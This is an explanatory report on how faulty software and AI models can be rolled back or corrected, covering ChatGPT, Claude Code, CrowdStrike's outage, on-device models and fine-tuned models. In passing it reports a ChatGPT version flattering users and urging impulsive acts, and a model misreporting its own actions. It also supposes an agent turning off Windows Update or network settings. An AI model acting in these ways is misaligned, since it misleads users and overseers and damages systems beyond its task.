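A rollback changes how the model behaves from then on, but everything the faulty version produced remains. OpenAI said that the April 2025 update had sometimes fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. If someone sent their employer a furious email that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement, Monday's rollback did not retract it.

A rollback leaves more unrepaired with agents than with chatbots, because agents act directly on files, accounts and other systems. Claude Code had at least one of its three faults for most of the time between 4 March and 20 April 2026. If a developer accepted poor code from it in that period, the code stayed in the project after the corrections, and other people may have built on it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the assistant themselves,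 but that in an automated pipeline it may not show until three tasks later.

How hard it is to undo an agent's work depends on what the agent did. Programmers keep a history of their code and can reverse a single change, though this gets harder once later changes rely on it. A company can correct a customer's record if it has kept the old value in a log or a backup. It can't reliably recall an email sent to a customer, so the best it can do is send a correction.

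Somebody also has to find the affected work. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings, but the symptoms match. An organisation without such records would struggle to tell which of its files a faulty version had changed.

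The provider may not be able to do this search for its customers. Anthropic says its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at people's conversations, which slowed its investigation in 2025. In that case, the customer has to look for the damage. Asking the model what it did is not a safe substitute, because a model can misreport its own actions, a fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the damage in advance. In September 2025 it added principles for agents to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wants agents to prefer reversible actions, and to minimize and disclose irreversible ones. This should help when an agent follows these principles but has another fault, such as being bad at arithmetic. It offers less protection if the fault is that the agent ignores them.

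Stored memories can carry a fault across a rollback. ChatGPT can save details about a user and supply them to the model in later conversations. Suppose the flattering version had saved a note that a user's business plan was brilliant. The restored version would treat that note as a fact about the user. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Deleting every memory from the affected days would remove such notes, but also useful details such as the user's allergies and their children's names. Reopening an old conversation poses the same problem, because the restored model processes the faulty version's answers before writing its own.

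Customers may also have adapted to the newer version. Each model behaves a little differently, and Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing it. The limit on answer length was part of this work, since Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. But the limit also applied to two older models, and the 3% drop appeared in one of those too. Similarly, if a business rewrites its prompts for a new model, they could work worse on the older one after a rollback. After six months, a customer might have hundreds of rewritten prompts, along with fine-tuned models built on the newer version.

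LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quotes an interviewee, Jethwa, who wants providers to tell customers what changed, when it changed and who was affected. Knowing the dates at least lets a customer narrow the search. Anthropic published the dates for all three Claude Code faults. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April, after concluding that the reasoning bug had probably used up their allowances faster than normal.

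### When the old software cannot read the new data

A rollback can also fail because the faulty release has changed data that the old one needs. Suppose an AI assistant saves its notes about users in XML format, and a new release saves them in JSON instead. The new release writes 10,000 notes before the company discovers a fault and goes back to the old one. The old release worked before the update, but it can read only XML, so it cannot open any of those 10,000 notes.

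AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* uses the same two formats to explain how Amazon avoids this. Its engineers split the change into two releases. The first lets every server read JSON while they all still write XML, and after the second they start writing JSON.

| Release | Can read | Writes | Where the company can safely return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | XML | XML | (starting point) |
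| Version 2, "prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | Version 1, because no JSON exists yet |
| Version 3, "activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | Version 2 only |

Once version 3 is running, the company can roll back to version 2 but not to version 1. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days before releasing version 3, until it is confident that it will not need version 1 again. It also checks that every server has installed version 2, since any that missed it would be unable to read the new notes. The software must still be able to read XML until somebody has converted all the old notes.

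Besides data on a disk, signals between servers can cause trouble during a rollback. AWS describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are still working. If a new release changes the interval to ten seconds, an old server that receives no signal for more than five seconds will treat the other as failed and close the connection. Old and new servers run side by side for hours during a staged rollback, so a mismatch like this can interrupt the service even when each version works well by itself.

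Engineers can look for these problems by rehearsing the rollback. Amazon installs a release on about half of a test system, then on all of it, and then removes it in the same stages while imitating customers' traffic. The engineers of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, do this before every release, according to a paper quoted by Willison (2022). They had learned that a rollback may not return the system to its earlier state, and that tests often leave out the rollback.

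A model's weights seldom cause this kind of trouble, because ordinary use does not change them and the model receives a conversation as text that another model can usually read too. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. The risk comes from the software around the model, which saves memories, files and records of an agent's work. If a provider releases new weights and a new storage format on the same day, it may be able to reverse only the weights.

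### When the provider has retired the old model

Providers stop offering old models quite soon. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later. It retired GPT-5.5 in October. The company has said it retired earlier models because few people were using them and it wanted to serve its newest ones better.

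OpenAI can retire a model from ChatGPT and keep running it on its servers for API users, as it did with GPT-5.5, which makes the model fairly simple to restore. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to all paying users within days of removing it in August 2025. Altman promised plenty of notice before any further removal. OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out 15 days later, again leaving API access unchanged.

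A model that no longer runs anywhere is harder to bring back, even if the provider has kept the weights. The provider would have to find chips for it and get it working with serving software that has changed since it last ran. Changes to this software can cause faults in an old model. Opus 3's weights dated from early 2024, but it developed a fault in August 2025 because Anthropic had changed code that several of its models shared. If nobody was using a model, nobody would complain about it, so a fault like that could go unnoticed until the provider needed the model for a rollback.

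A provider may also delete the weights. O'Brien and colleagues list this among their corrections as the most drastic form of shutdown, for a model too dangerous to keep. Deletion protects against theft and misuse, but the provider cannot go back to the old model if its replacement turns out to be worse.

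## How does recovery time grow with the number of machines?

OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o on a service with 500 million weekly users, and the rollback would probably have taken about as long with 50 million. Manual repair takes longer when there are more machines. One technician needs ten times as long to fix 1,000 crashed laptops as to fix 100.

### A formula for each kind of recovery

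If a provider reloads its servers one group at a time, and each group is a share *f* of the total and takes *t* hours, the rollback takes *t* / *f* hours, whatever the total number of servers. This is because a provider with 100,000 servers can spare more of them at a time than a provider with 1,000. Very large services may have extra delays, for instance when thousands of servers copy the weights from the same storage, but the time barely depends on how many people use the model.

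When technicians repair machines by hand, the work adds

*T* = *N* × *q* × *m* / *k*

minutes to the recovery. *N* is the number of affected machines, and *q* is the hands-on share, the fraction that a person must repair individually. Each repair takes *m* minutes, and *k* technicians work at the same time. The vendor's own work of preparing and issuing a correction comes on top of this.

When machines are repaired individually, a company with twice as many machines and twice as many technicians would finish in the same time. But companies hire technicians for ordinary days, when only a few machines need a visit. With central rollback, a provider with ten times as many servers doesn't need ten times as many engineers, since one script can reload them all.

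### ECU Health's repair in numbers

ECU Health made 729 manual repairs after 8,647 crashes, so its *q* was about 8.4%. Dennis and colleagues do not report how long each repair took or how many people were repairing machines at once. The figures below use assumed values of 20 minutes per repair and 30 technicians working at once. Thirty is plausible because ECU Health's 26-person clinical informatics team helped the service desk and other IT staff that day.

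| Machines repaired by hand | Share of 8,647 | Time with 30 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 729 (ECU Health's count) | 8.4% | 8 hours |
| 2,160 | 25% | 24 hours |
| 4,324 | 50% | 48 hours |
| 8,647 | 100% | 96 hours |

The estimate of eight hours roughly fits what happened. The informatics staff arrived at the hospitals between 6 and 7 a.m., and at 4:32 p.m. the group closed the command centres at its community hospitals and let the main one work remotely. The match only weakly supports the assumed values, because 40 minutes and 60 technicians would give the same estimate.

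In the formula, halving the hands-on share saves as much time as halving the minutes per machine or doubling the technicians. In practice, the hands-on share matters most because it can change by much more. At ECU Health, rebooting left only about a twelfth of the 8,647 crashed machines needing manual repair. To repair all of them by hand in the same eight hours, the group would have needed about 356 technicians instead of 30, or 30 technicians who could each fix a machine in 1.7 minutes. A barcode scanner that types in recovery keys saves some minutes on each repair, but a correction that reaches the machine automatically removes the need for a visit.

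At these rates, a site could repair up to 2,160 machines in the 24 hours that the GPT-4o rollback took, and ECU Health could repair its 729 in about a third of that time. So a well-staffed organisation can recover as fast as a hosted service if only a small share of its machines need hands-on repair, but it needs far more labour. Keeping 30 technicians at work for 24 hours takes 90 people on eight-hour shifts, and they repair the machines of only one organisation.

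OpenAI's engineers restored the model once for everybody, but after the CrowdStrike update every customer had to find its own technicians. If 8.4% of the 8.5 million devices in Microsoft's estimate had needed a 20-minute visit, technicians would have made more than 700,000 repairs, taking almost 240,000 hours. The real total could have been several times higher or lower, depending on what share of devices elsewhere needed hands-on repair.

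### Why real repairs take longer

The 20 minutes per repair includes time to walk to the next ward but not to drive to another site. If a technician spends two hours travelling to and from a branch office to repair ten crashed computers, each repair takes an average of 32 minutes instead of 20.

The technicians also have to be where the machines are. United Airlines repaired 26,000 machines, an average of 71 per airport. At 20 minutes per machine, one technician could repair 71 in about 24 hours. But an airport with 1,000 crashed machines would need 14 technicians to finish in that time, and technicians with little to do at small airports would have to fly there to help.

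When an employee works from home, either a technician has to explain the repair over the phone or the employee has to bring the laptop in. Somebody who has never opened a command window will probably need longer than 20 minutes on the phone, and the technician can't start another repair during the call.

A few repairs take much longer than the rest because the recovery key is missing. If technicians had been unable to find the key for 36 of ECU Health's 729 machines, about 5%, and had spent two hours reinstalling Windows on each, recovery would have taken about ten hours instead of eight. The formula is based on technicians sharing the work evenly, so the last machine would come back even later if one of them got several of the two-hour jobs.

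The order of repair has no effect on when the last machine is fixed, but it can determine how soon an organisation is working again. A hospital ward can manage for a while with one working computer. ECU Health's command centre first sent people to places where many workstations were down or where delays could affect care. A company that repairs machines in the order people report them might fix 50 office laptops before the server that all of them need.

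Many organisations also needed technicians on the same day. Smaller businesses often share an outside IT contractor, and a contractor with 30 technicians and five clients the size of ECU Health would need about 40 hours to serve all five. Hiring more people is difficult when every other contractor is busy too. ECU Health could call on its informaticists, who normally work with doctors and nurses on clinical software, because they had picked up other IT skills on the job. Dennis and colleagues say the regular IT teams could not have managed the outage alone, and that larger institutions can often mobilise people faster than small ones.

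### How long hospitals were offline

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego were already scanning American hospitals' computer systems for signs of ransomware when the CrowdStrike outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses those scans to measure how long hospitals' systems were unreachable.

They studied hospitals that use health-record software from Epic, a large American supplier. Every three hours, their system tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many answered. It recorded an outage when the count differed from the hospital's average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, and treated the outage as over when the count recovered. A separate scan every two and a half hours tested the connections that other software uses to request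 patients' records.

The scans detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. In the paper's recovery figures, 321 "services" (58.1%) were back within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were out for more than 48. These percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals where the address scans found a disruption, rather than the 1,098 disrupted services that the researchers examined, so the figures probably describe hospitals. A hospital's downtime was that of its slowest network to recover, so some of its services may have returned much earlier.

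The health-record connections recovered at a similar speed. After the update, connections failed at 52 organisations with a total of 299 hospitals, and the median outage lasted 5.1 hours.

Differences in staffing and repair work could produce this wide range. If one hospital had twice the share of machines needing hands-on repair as another, half as many technicians and repairs that took twice as long, it would need eight times as long to recover, or 48 hours instead of six. However, Tully and colleagues had no data on staff or on the number of crashed machines, so their results can't show whether these differences explain why some hospitals recovered faster than others.

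The study's scans could detect only systems that face the internet, which are mostly servers. A hospital's servers might have responded normally after six hours while hundreds of computers on its wards still showed a blue screen. At ECU Health, the health record stayed available throughout, and most of the manual work was on workstations. The study therefore probably understates how long full repair took. It could also miss systems behind firewalls or in the cloud, and scans every three hours are too infrequent to time a short outage precisely.

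Few of the failures were coincidental. An average of six health-record connections failed each day in the two weeks before the update, compared with 128 on 19 July. The effect on patients is less clear. The researchers judged that 239 of the 1,098 services directly affected patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

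### What the worldwide percentages count

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures overstate the progress of the repair because they include sensors on machines that never crashed.

Suppose 3% of all the sensors on CrowdStrike's Windows machines were still offline on 24 July. That would be 5% of the crashed machines if 60% had crashed, as at ECU Health, or 15% if only 20% had. The true shares may be lower, because some of the missing sensors were probably on computers that their owners had switched off. A few per cent of the machines were still offline after five days, and it took another five to bring that down to about 1%. The last to recover presumably included laptops whose owners were on holiday and machines with missing keys.

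An online sensor shows that its machine is running, but not that the organization has resumed normal operations. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling hundreds of flights a day after it had repaired most of its systems.

### Delta's extra days

Delta took much longer to recover than its rivals. On Monday 22 July, three days after the update, it cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule. United, American and JetBlue cancelled fewer than 200 between them, according to Webster's *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* (2024). Delta's flights returned to normal on Thursday, after more than 7,000 cancellations. The disruption affected 1.3 million customers and cost the airline $500 million, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026).

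Part of the delay came from the number of machines. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than 13,000 hours, or about three days for 185 people working around the clock. This estimate may be too high, because one administrator can often work on several servers from a single desk, which can make them quicker to repair than laptops.

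But United had also repaired tens of thousands of machines, and it was flying almost normally by Monday. Delta's chief information officer, Rahul Samant, told employees that everything was running except the crew software. Kathleen Bangs, a former airline pilot and a spokesperson for the flight-tracking company FlightAware, told Webster that Delta pilots were in position and ready to fly, but they couldn't get into the system or it didn't recognise them.

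An airline's crew software goes out of date during an outage because crews and aircraft keep moving. When it restarts, it has to process the changes it missed while new ones arrive. If it missed *B* hours of changes and can process them at *r* times the rate at which new ones arrive, it needs *B* / (*r* − 1) hours to catch up. For example, if it missed 12 hours of changes and processes them 25% faster than new ones arrive, catching up takes 48 hours. Every cancelled flight also creates more changes, because its crew needs a new assignment. If changes arrive faster than the software can process them, it falls further behind even when every server is working.

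Southwest Airlines had this problem in December 2022, when winter storms disrupted its operations and it cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in a little over a week. Bangs said that its crew system could never catch up on past changes while also scheduling crews for that day and the next. Delta's outage fell on its busiest weekend of the summer, when more than 90% of seats were booked, so it had few left for stranded passengers.

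CrowdStrike and Microsoft disputed Delta's account of the delay. In August 2024 Microsoft's lawyers wrote that Delta had turned down free help, and that its crew system apparently ran on other companies' technology rather than Windows. CrowdStrike also said that Delta had declined its help, and blamed the slow recovery on old technology. Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in its systems, and said that at least half of its IT systems worldwide used Windows. The crew system could therefore have stopped receiving data from other systems even if it did not crash itself. If Microsoft was right about the crew system, repairing the Windows machines faster would have shortened Delta's disruption only by letting that system start catching up sooner.

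The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation of Delta that July and closed it without a penalty in November 2025, but the decision became public only the following June (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The department said Delta had given passengers prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

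Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of Delta's claims, including fraud by omission, but allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed most of it. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to less than $10 million.

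In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said that its case with Delta was still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The case may produce repair records that show how much of Delta's delay came from crashed machines and how much from the crew software. In May 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate lawsuit by airline passengers.

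## Can a faulty model on a phone or PC be reverted from a distance?

The maker of a faulty on-device model can usually correct it remotely, as long as the device still starts and can go online. The maker usually sends a newer model or switches off the feature that uses the faulty one, then waits for each device to download the change. This is rarely a true rollback, because most phones and PCs don't keep the old model for long, if at all.

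An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, using weights stored there. These models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude and do simpler tasks such as proofreading messages, transcribing speech and spotting scams. Google's Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). That is about 16 times the number of Windows machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed. The documentation for Apple's and Microsoft's models gives no comparable figure.

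### How a new model reaches the device

Apple delivers its model with the operating system. It warns app developers in *Foundation Models updates* that the model changes when a person updates to iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. The phone's owner therefore starts the change, by installing the update or leaving automatic updates on. Apple may also be able to replace the model without updating the operating system. A developer commenting on the website NatashaTheRobot recalls Apple engineers saying in 2025 that new models would come with new versions of the system, but people testing the first beta of iOS 26 had received a model update through their Apple Intelligence settings.

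On Android phones, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano so that individual apps don't have to, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. On desktop computers, Google's Chrome browser manages its own copy. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new model each time it starts. It keeps using the current model while it downloads the full new one, then switches without interruption.

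Steiner, a Google engineer, told Ellis, a Chrome user, in a forum exchange that users won't know when a model update has happened (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). Users who don't want to wait for the next restart can open a special page in the browser and press "Check for update", as Steiner advised another user in *Nano not downloading* (2025).

Microsoft's language model, Phi Silica, runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a separate processor for AI work. Windows Update downloads and installs new versions automatically, according to Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for one such version. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counted 62 Phi Silica updates that Microsoft had listed by August 2026. There were fewer new versions than that, because Microsoft issues separate updates for different makes of chip. Still, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component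 updates* (2026) observed that models changed every few weeks, with no visible difference and no detailed notes on what was new. If users complained of worse summaries, an administrator would struggle to tell whether an update had caused the problem.

### Whether the old model is still there

AICore comes closest to a real rollback. When it installs a new version of Gemini Nano, it keeps the old version for up to three days. If the new version "encounters an error", the phone can return to the old one instantly, without downloading gigabytes again, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. Once the system confirms that the update is stable, it deletes the old version.

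Google doesn't define an error on that page. The term presumably covers a model that fails to load, but not one that loads properly and writes false summaries, because the phone can't detect that they are false. People have to notice that kind of fault, and three days may not be long enough. OpenAI needed about three days to be sure that its April 2025 update was at fault, and by then a phone might already have deleted the old model. Google describes the return to the old model as automatic, and mentions no button for the owner to press or command for the company to send.

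The other three systems have no documented way for an ordinary user to restore an earlier model. Chrome's documentation covers downloading, updating and deleting the model, but not restoring an earlier one. Each Phi Silica update replaces the previous one, and Microsoft's notice gives no steps for removing an update. Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme, where developers can compare it with the new one. Apple's developer guide, *Updating prompts for new model versions*, therefore calls it essential to record the old model's output.

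A maker could get round this by publishing the old weights again under a new version number. None of the three companies describes doing this, but their delivery systems would probably treat the old weights like any other update. In Chrome this would use no more data than usual, because every update downloads the complete model. On an iPhone the old model would probably have to wait for the next iOS release. The maker would also have to check whether anything now depends on the newer model, including adapters, the small add-ons that developers train for one version of a model.

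App developers can't restore Apple's old model, but they can roll back their own prompts. Apple suggests that an app fetch its prompts from the developer's server each time it opens and keep a copy for use offline. If a prompt works badly with the new model, the developer can put the old wording back on the server, and each phone will download it the next time the app is opened online. A developer who writes the prompt into the app has to release a new version of the app to change it.

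Removing the model is often easier than reverting it. Google told 9to5Google (2026) that in February it began letting people turn off and remove Chrome's model. A company can do the same on all the computers it manages by setting a policy that disables the feature. Chrome then deletes the model even if someone is using it. On Windows, Notebookcheck found that users could remove only one of the system's nine AI components, an image generator, though they could stop individual apps from using the local models. A test version of Windows has since shown an uninstall button for Phi Silica, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models*.

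### Devices that are offline or have updates turned off

Google promotes Gemini Nano partly because it works in airplane mode. Unlike a hosted model, which can't be used without a connection, a faulty on-device model will keep giving bad answers offline until the device reconnects and downloads the replacement.

Turning off updates can remove a model or leave it in place, depending on the system. Once a user disables Chrome's model, the browser removes it and stops updating it, so no faulty copy remains. An iPhone whose owner never installs iOS updates keeps its current model. This protects the phone from a faulty new model but also leaves a faulty current one in place.

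On Windows, a model correction can depend on other updates. The August 2026 version of Phi Silica required the latest cumulative update, the monthly package of general Windows fixes. A company that holds those packages back for a few weeks of testing would presumably have to finish testing before its PCs could receive a corrected model. An administrator can download the monthly package on another computer and copy it to machines with no internet connection. According to Windows Latest, these packages have grown to between 4 and 5 gigabytes because they include the AI models.

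A download can also stop partway. In the summer of 2026, people testing iOS 27 reported that files for the new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had not finished downloading. One wrote in a forum thread, *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, that the phone could not fall back on the old Siri, so the assistant did not answer at all. Restarting the phone and changing networks had not helped. This is one person's account of test software, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The phone still worked and could have installed a later version of iOS.

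### The false headlines on iPhones

Apple had to correct an on-device feature publicly in the winter of 2024–25. Its notification summaries condense several alerts from one app into a line or two. A small Apple model writes them on the phone, as Willison (2024) understood it. In December 2024, within days of the feature's launch in Britain, a summary of BBC News alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The BBC said the same summary was accurate about Syria and South Korea.

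A similar error had occurred on 21 November, when a summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested" although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

The BBC had complained to Apple about its AI notification summary feature by 14 December. On 3 January, the feature sent a notification that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when the contest had barely begun, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). Apple first responded three days later. It said it would make clearer which notifications were AI summaries but would not pause the feature, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Critics said this did not go far enough.

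By 16 January Apple had suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a beta of iOS 18.3, the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple released the finished version on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025).

The public correction therefore came at least 44 days after the BBC's complaint and 67 days after the error about Netanyahu. Apple spent at least 33 of the 44 days deciding to suspend the feature. Building and testing iOS 18.3 took the other 11, although the beta reached some users earlier. Once OpenAI had decided to restore the old GPT-4o, it took about one day to do so. Apple took about 11 times as long after making its decision.

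The 27 January release took effect only on phones whose owners installed it. A phone that stayed on iOS 18.2 would presumably have gone on summarising the news. Its owner could turn the summaries off, which was quicker than updating.

Apple stopped summarising news alerts without rolling anything back. The summary feature was only a few months old, so no earlier version was known to be reliable. Apple also didn't need to replace the model, because it only had to stop iOS from passing news alerts to it. The model continued to summarise alerts from other apps, and iOS now displayed those summaries in italics.

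News summaries returned in another beta on 22 July 2025, and later in the finished iOS 26. People now had to opt in, and saw a red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported. Apple said it had improved the summaries, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). The warning remained in August 2026, when Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers to supply news to Siri (Pearl, 2026, *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*).

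### Faults that block their own correction

A model that gives bad answers usually doesn't prevent a remote fix, because the program that downloads updates doesn't rely on the model. iPhones that were showing false headlines, for example, could still start, connect to Apple and install iOS 18.3. The correction may take weeks, but it doesn't require a technician's visit.

A fault in privileged software can be much worse, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. That outage did not involve the machine-learning models that help CrowdStrike's sensor recognise malware.

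CrowdStrike ships the models in its sensor with full sensor releases. According to the company's review of the outage, it tests each release on its own computers, then with early adopters, and then offers it to everyone. A customer who stayed one release behind would probably hear about a bad model before installing it. The faster channel that carried the faulty file had no such stages.

A model could still cause the same kind of crash. To the program that loads it, a model is a file of data, much like the rules in Channel File 291. If engineers trained a malware model on 21 measurements of each program but the sensor's code supplied only 20, the code might read past the end of its list and crash Windows, as it did in 2024. This is an inference from how the sensor failed, and no such incident involving a model is on record at CrowdStrike. The risk would grow if a security company moved its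 models to the fast channel to keep up with attackers, who change their methods every day.

Google and Microsoft have put their small language models where a fault is less dangerous. Google's AICore is a separate service that Android isolates from most other software, and it can't connect to the internet directly. If it crashed, Android would probably keep running. But a model also needs software that connects it to the device's chips. On Windows, this software is the Execution Provider, which Microsoft had updated 63 times by August 2026, according to Notebookcheck. A fault there could in principle affect a chip's driver, which may run in the kernel.

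With so many devices, even a rare failure would take a lot of work to repair. If a bad update left 1% of the 140 million Gemini Nano devices unable to start, 1.4 million would need hands-on repair. At 20 minutes each, the repairs would take about 467,000 hours, nearly twice the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, which assumes that the share of machines needing hands-on repair was the same everywhere as at ECU Health. Most phones also belong to people with no IT department, who would have to queue at repair shops or follow instructions on another device.

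Security software can also lose access to remote fixes without crashing. For example, a malware model might wrongly classify a Windows networking file as a virus, and the sensor might delete it. The computer would keep running but could no longer go online to download a corrected model. Like Apple's model, this one would only have given a wrong answer, but a program with wide permissions would have acted on it.

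### AI agents with access to the machine

An AI agent also acts on a model's answers. Google gives app developers a tool called AgentRunner that lets Gemini Nano carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. Apple added features for building agents in June 2026. On a phone, an agent inside an app can generally do only what the app may do, so a bad model in a recipe app might damage a user's shopping list but could not change how the phone installs updates.

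Agents on PCs often have more freedom. Claude Code, for example, can run commands with its user's permissions, and some people work from administrator accounts. The dangers below are inferred from those permissions, not from known incidents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why their PC is slow, and the agent's faulty model turns off Windows Update because it is using the processor. The PC speeds up and the user is pleased, but the PC will not receive the next security fix. If the model is Phi Silica, the PC will not receive a better version of it either, because that also comes through Windows Update.

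An agent could do similar damage by changing the network settings, blocking an update server in the firewall, or filling the disk so that a download of several gigabytes no longer fits. None of these would cause a blue screen, so the owner might not notice for months. The maker would see only that the computer had stopped requesting updates, which also happens when a laptop goes unused.

If the agent's model is hosted, the provider can restore the old weights within a day or so, and the agent will behave properly from then on. But restoring the weights won't turn Windows Update back on if the faulty agent turned it off. A hosted agent that breaks the PC's internet connection also loses access to its model, so it can do no further harm. An agent with an on-device model could keep working offline with the same faulty weights.

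In most of these cases the owner could repair the machine by changing a setting, without a USB stick or a recovery key. A technician could often do it remotely if the network still worked. Finding out which machines needed the repair would be the hard part. A company can lower the risk by running agents from standard accounts, since Windows does not let those accounts turn off its update service.

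## What happens when the model has been fine-tuned or copied by others?

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for everybody in April 2025 because everybody was using the same weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use. A law firm that has fine-tuned GPT-4o on its own contracts is using different weights, and restoring the original doesn't change them. The owner of a fine-tuned model has to do some of the work of any correction, and more of it when the developer can't access the weights.

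### Fine-tuned models on the provider's servers

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5,000 past claims so that it sorts new ones as the insurer's staff would. OpenAI stores and runs the resulting model on its own servers. If the latest round of training made the sorting worse, the insurer can switch back to its previous fine-tuned model, which may take a single edit to a settings file. OpenAI can also switch the model off from one place.

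A fault in the base model is harder to reverse. Fine-tuning starts from the base's weights and adjusts them, so the insurer's model can inherit the fault. To remove it, the insurer has to fine-tune a sound base on the same 5,000 claims and test the result on claims the model has not seen. The test is necessary because the same data produces a different model on a different base. OpenAI can't do the testing, since only the insurer knows how it wants its claims sorted.

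The insurer faces the same work when the provider retires the base model. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models due for removal, a fine-tuned model remains available only until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers fine-tune models.

| Date | Change for OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
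| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new ones |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, together with the models fine-tuned from them |

From 6 January the insurer will be unable to retrain its claims model through this service. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which the insurer would have to steer with prompts. Customers noticed this problem in April 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano. A reply on its developer forum, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), explained that customers could switch to the recommended substitute but not fine-tune it.

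Replacement models can be short-lived too. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers who would lose their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October. On 1 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano the following April. A customer who waited until 23 October to switch would have 160 days before having to switch again.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It reserves the right to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. An emergency shutdown would stop a dangerous fine-tuned model quickly but might leave its owner with no tested replacement.

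Another host may keep the same base model for longer. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI stops. It invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data, which means they would have to train and test their models again on Microsoft's service. New customers had to start by 31 March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced its own shutdown date.

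A hosted fine-tuned model readily meets two of the four conditions for an easy rollback, since it has a working recovery path and somebody with the authority to use it. An earlier version can be used only until its base model is retired. The main difficulty is that every fine-tuned model built on the base needs separate work.

### Adapters that fit only one base

Developers can also leave the base model's weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA trains two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, and the layer then uses

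*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. With *B* and *A* each 32 numbers wide, the two of them hold 128,000, or about 3% as many. Adapters for Apple's on-device model take up around 160 megabytes each, according to *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for app developers.

An adapter stores only the difference between what the base does and what the developer wants. Suppose the base answers 7 where the right answer is 10, so the adapter learns to add 3. If a better base answers 9, the old adapter raises that to 12, which is further from the right answer than the new base's own answer. A real adapter makes millions of such adjustments at once, and nobody has tested them on the new base. If the new base has layers of a different size, the adapter doesn't fit at all.

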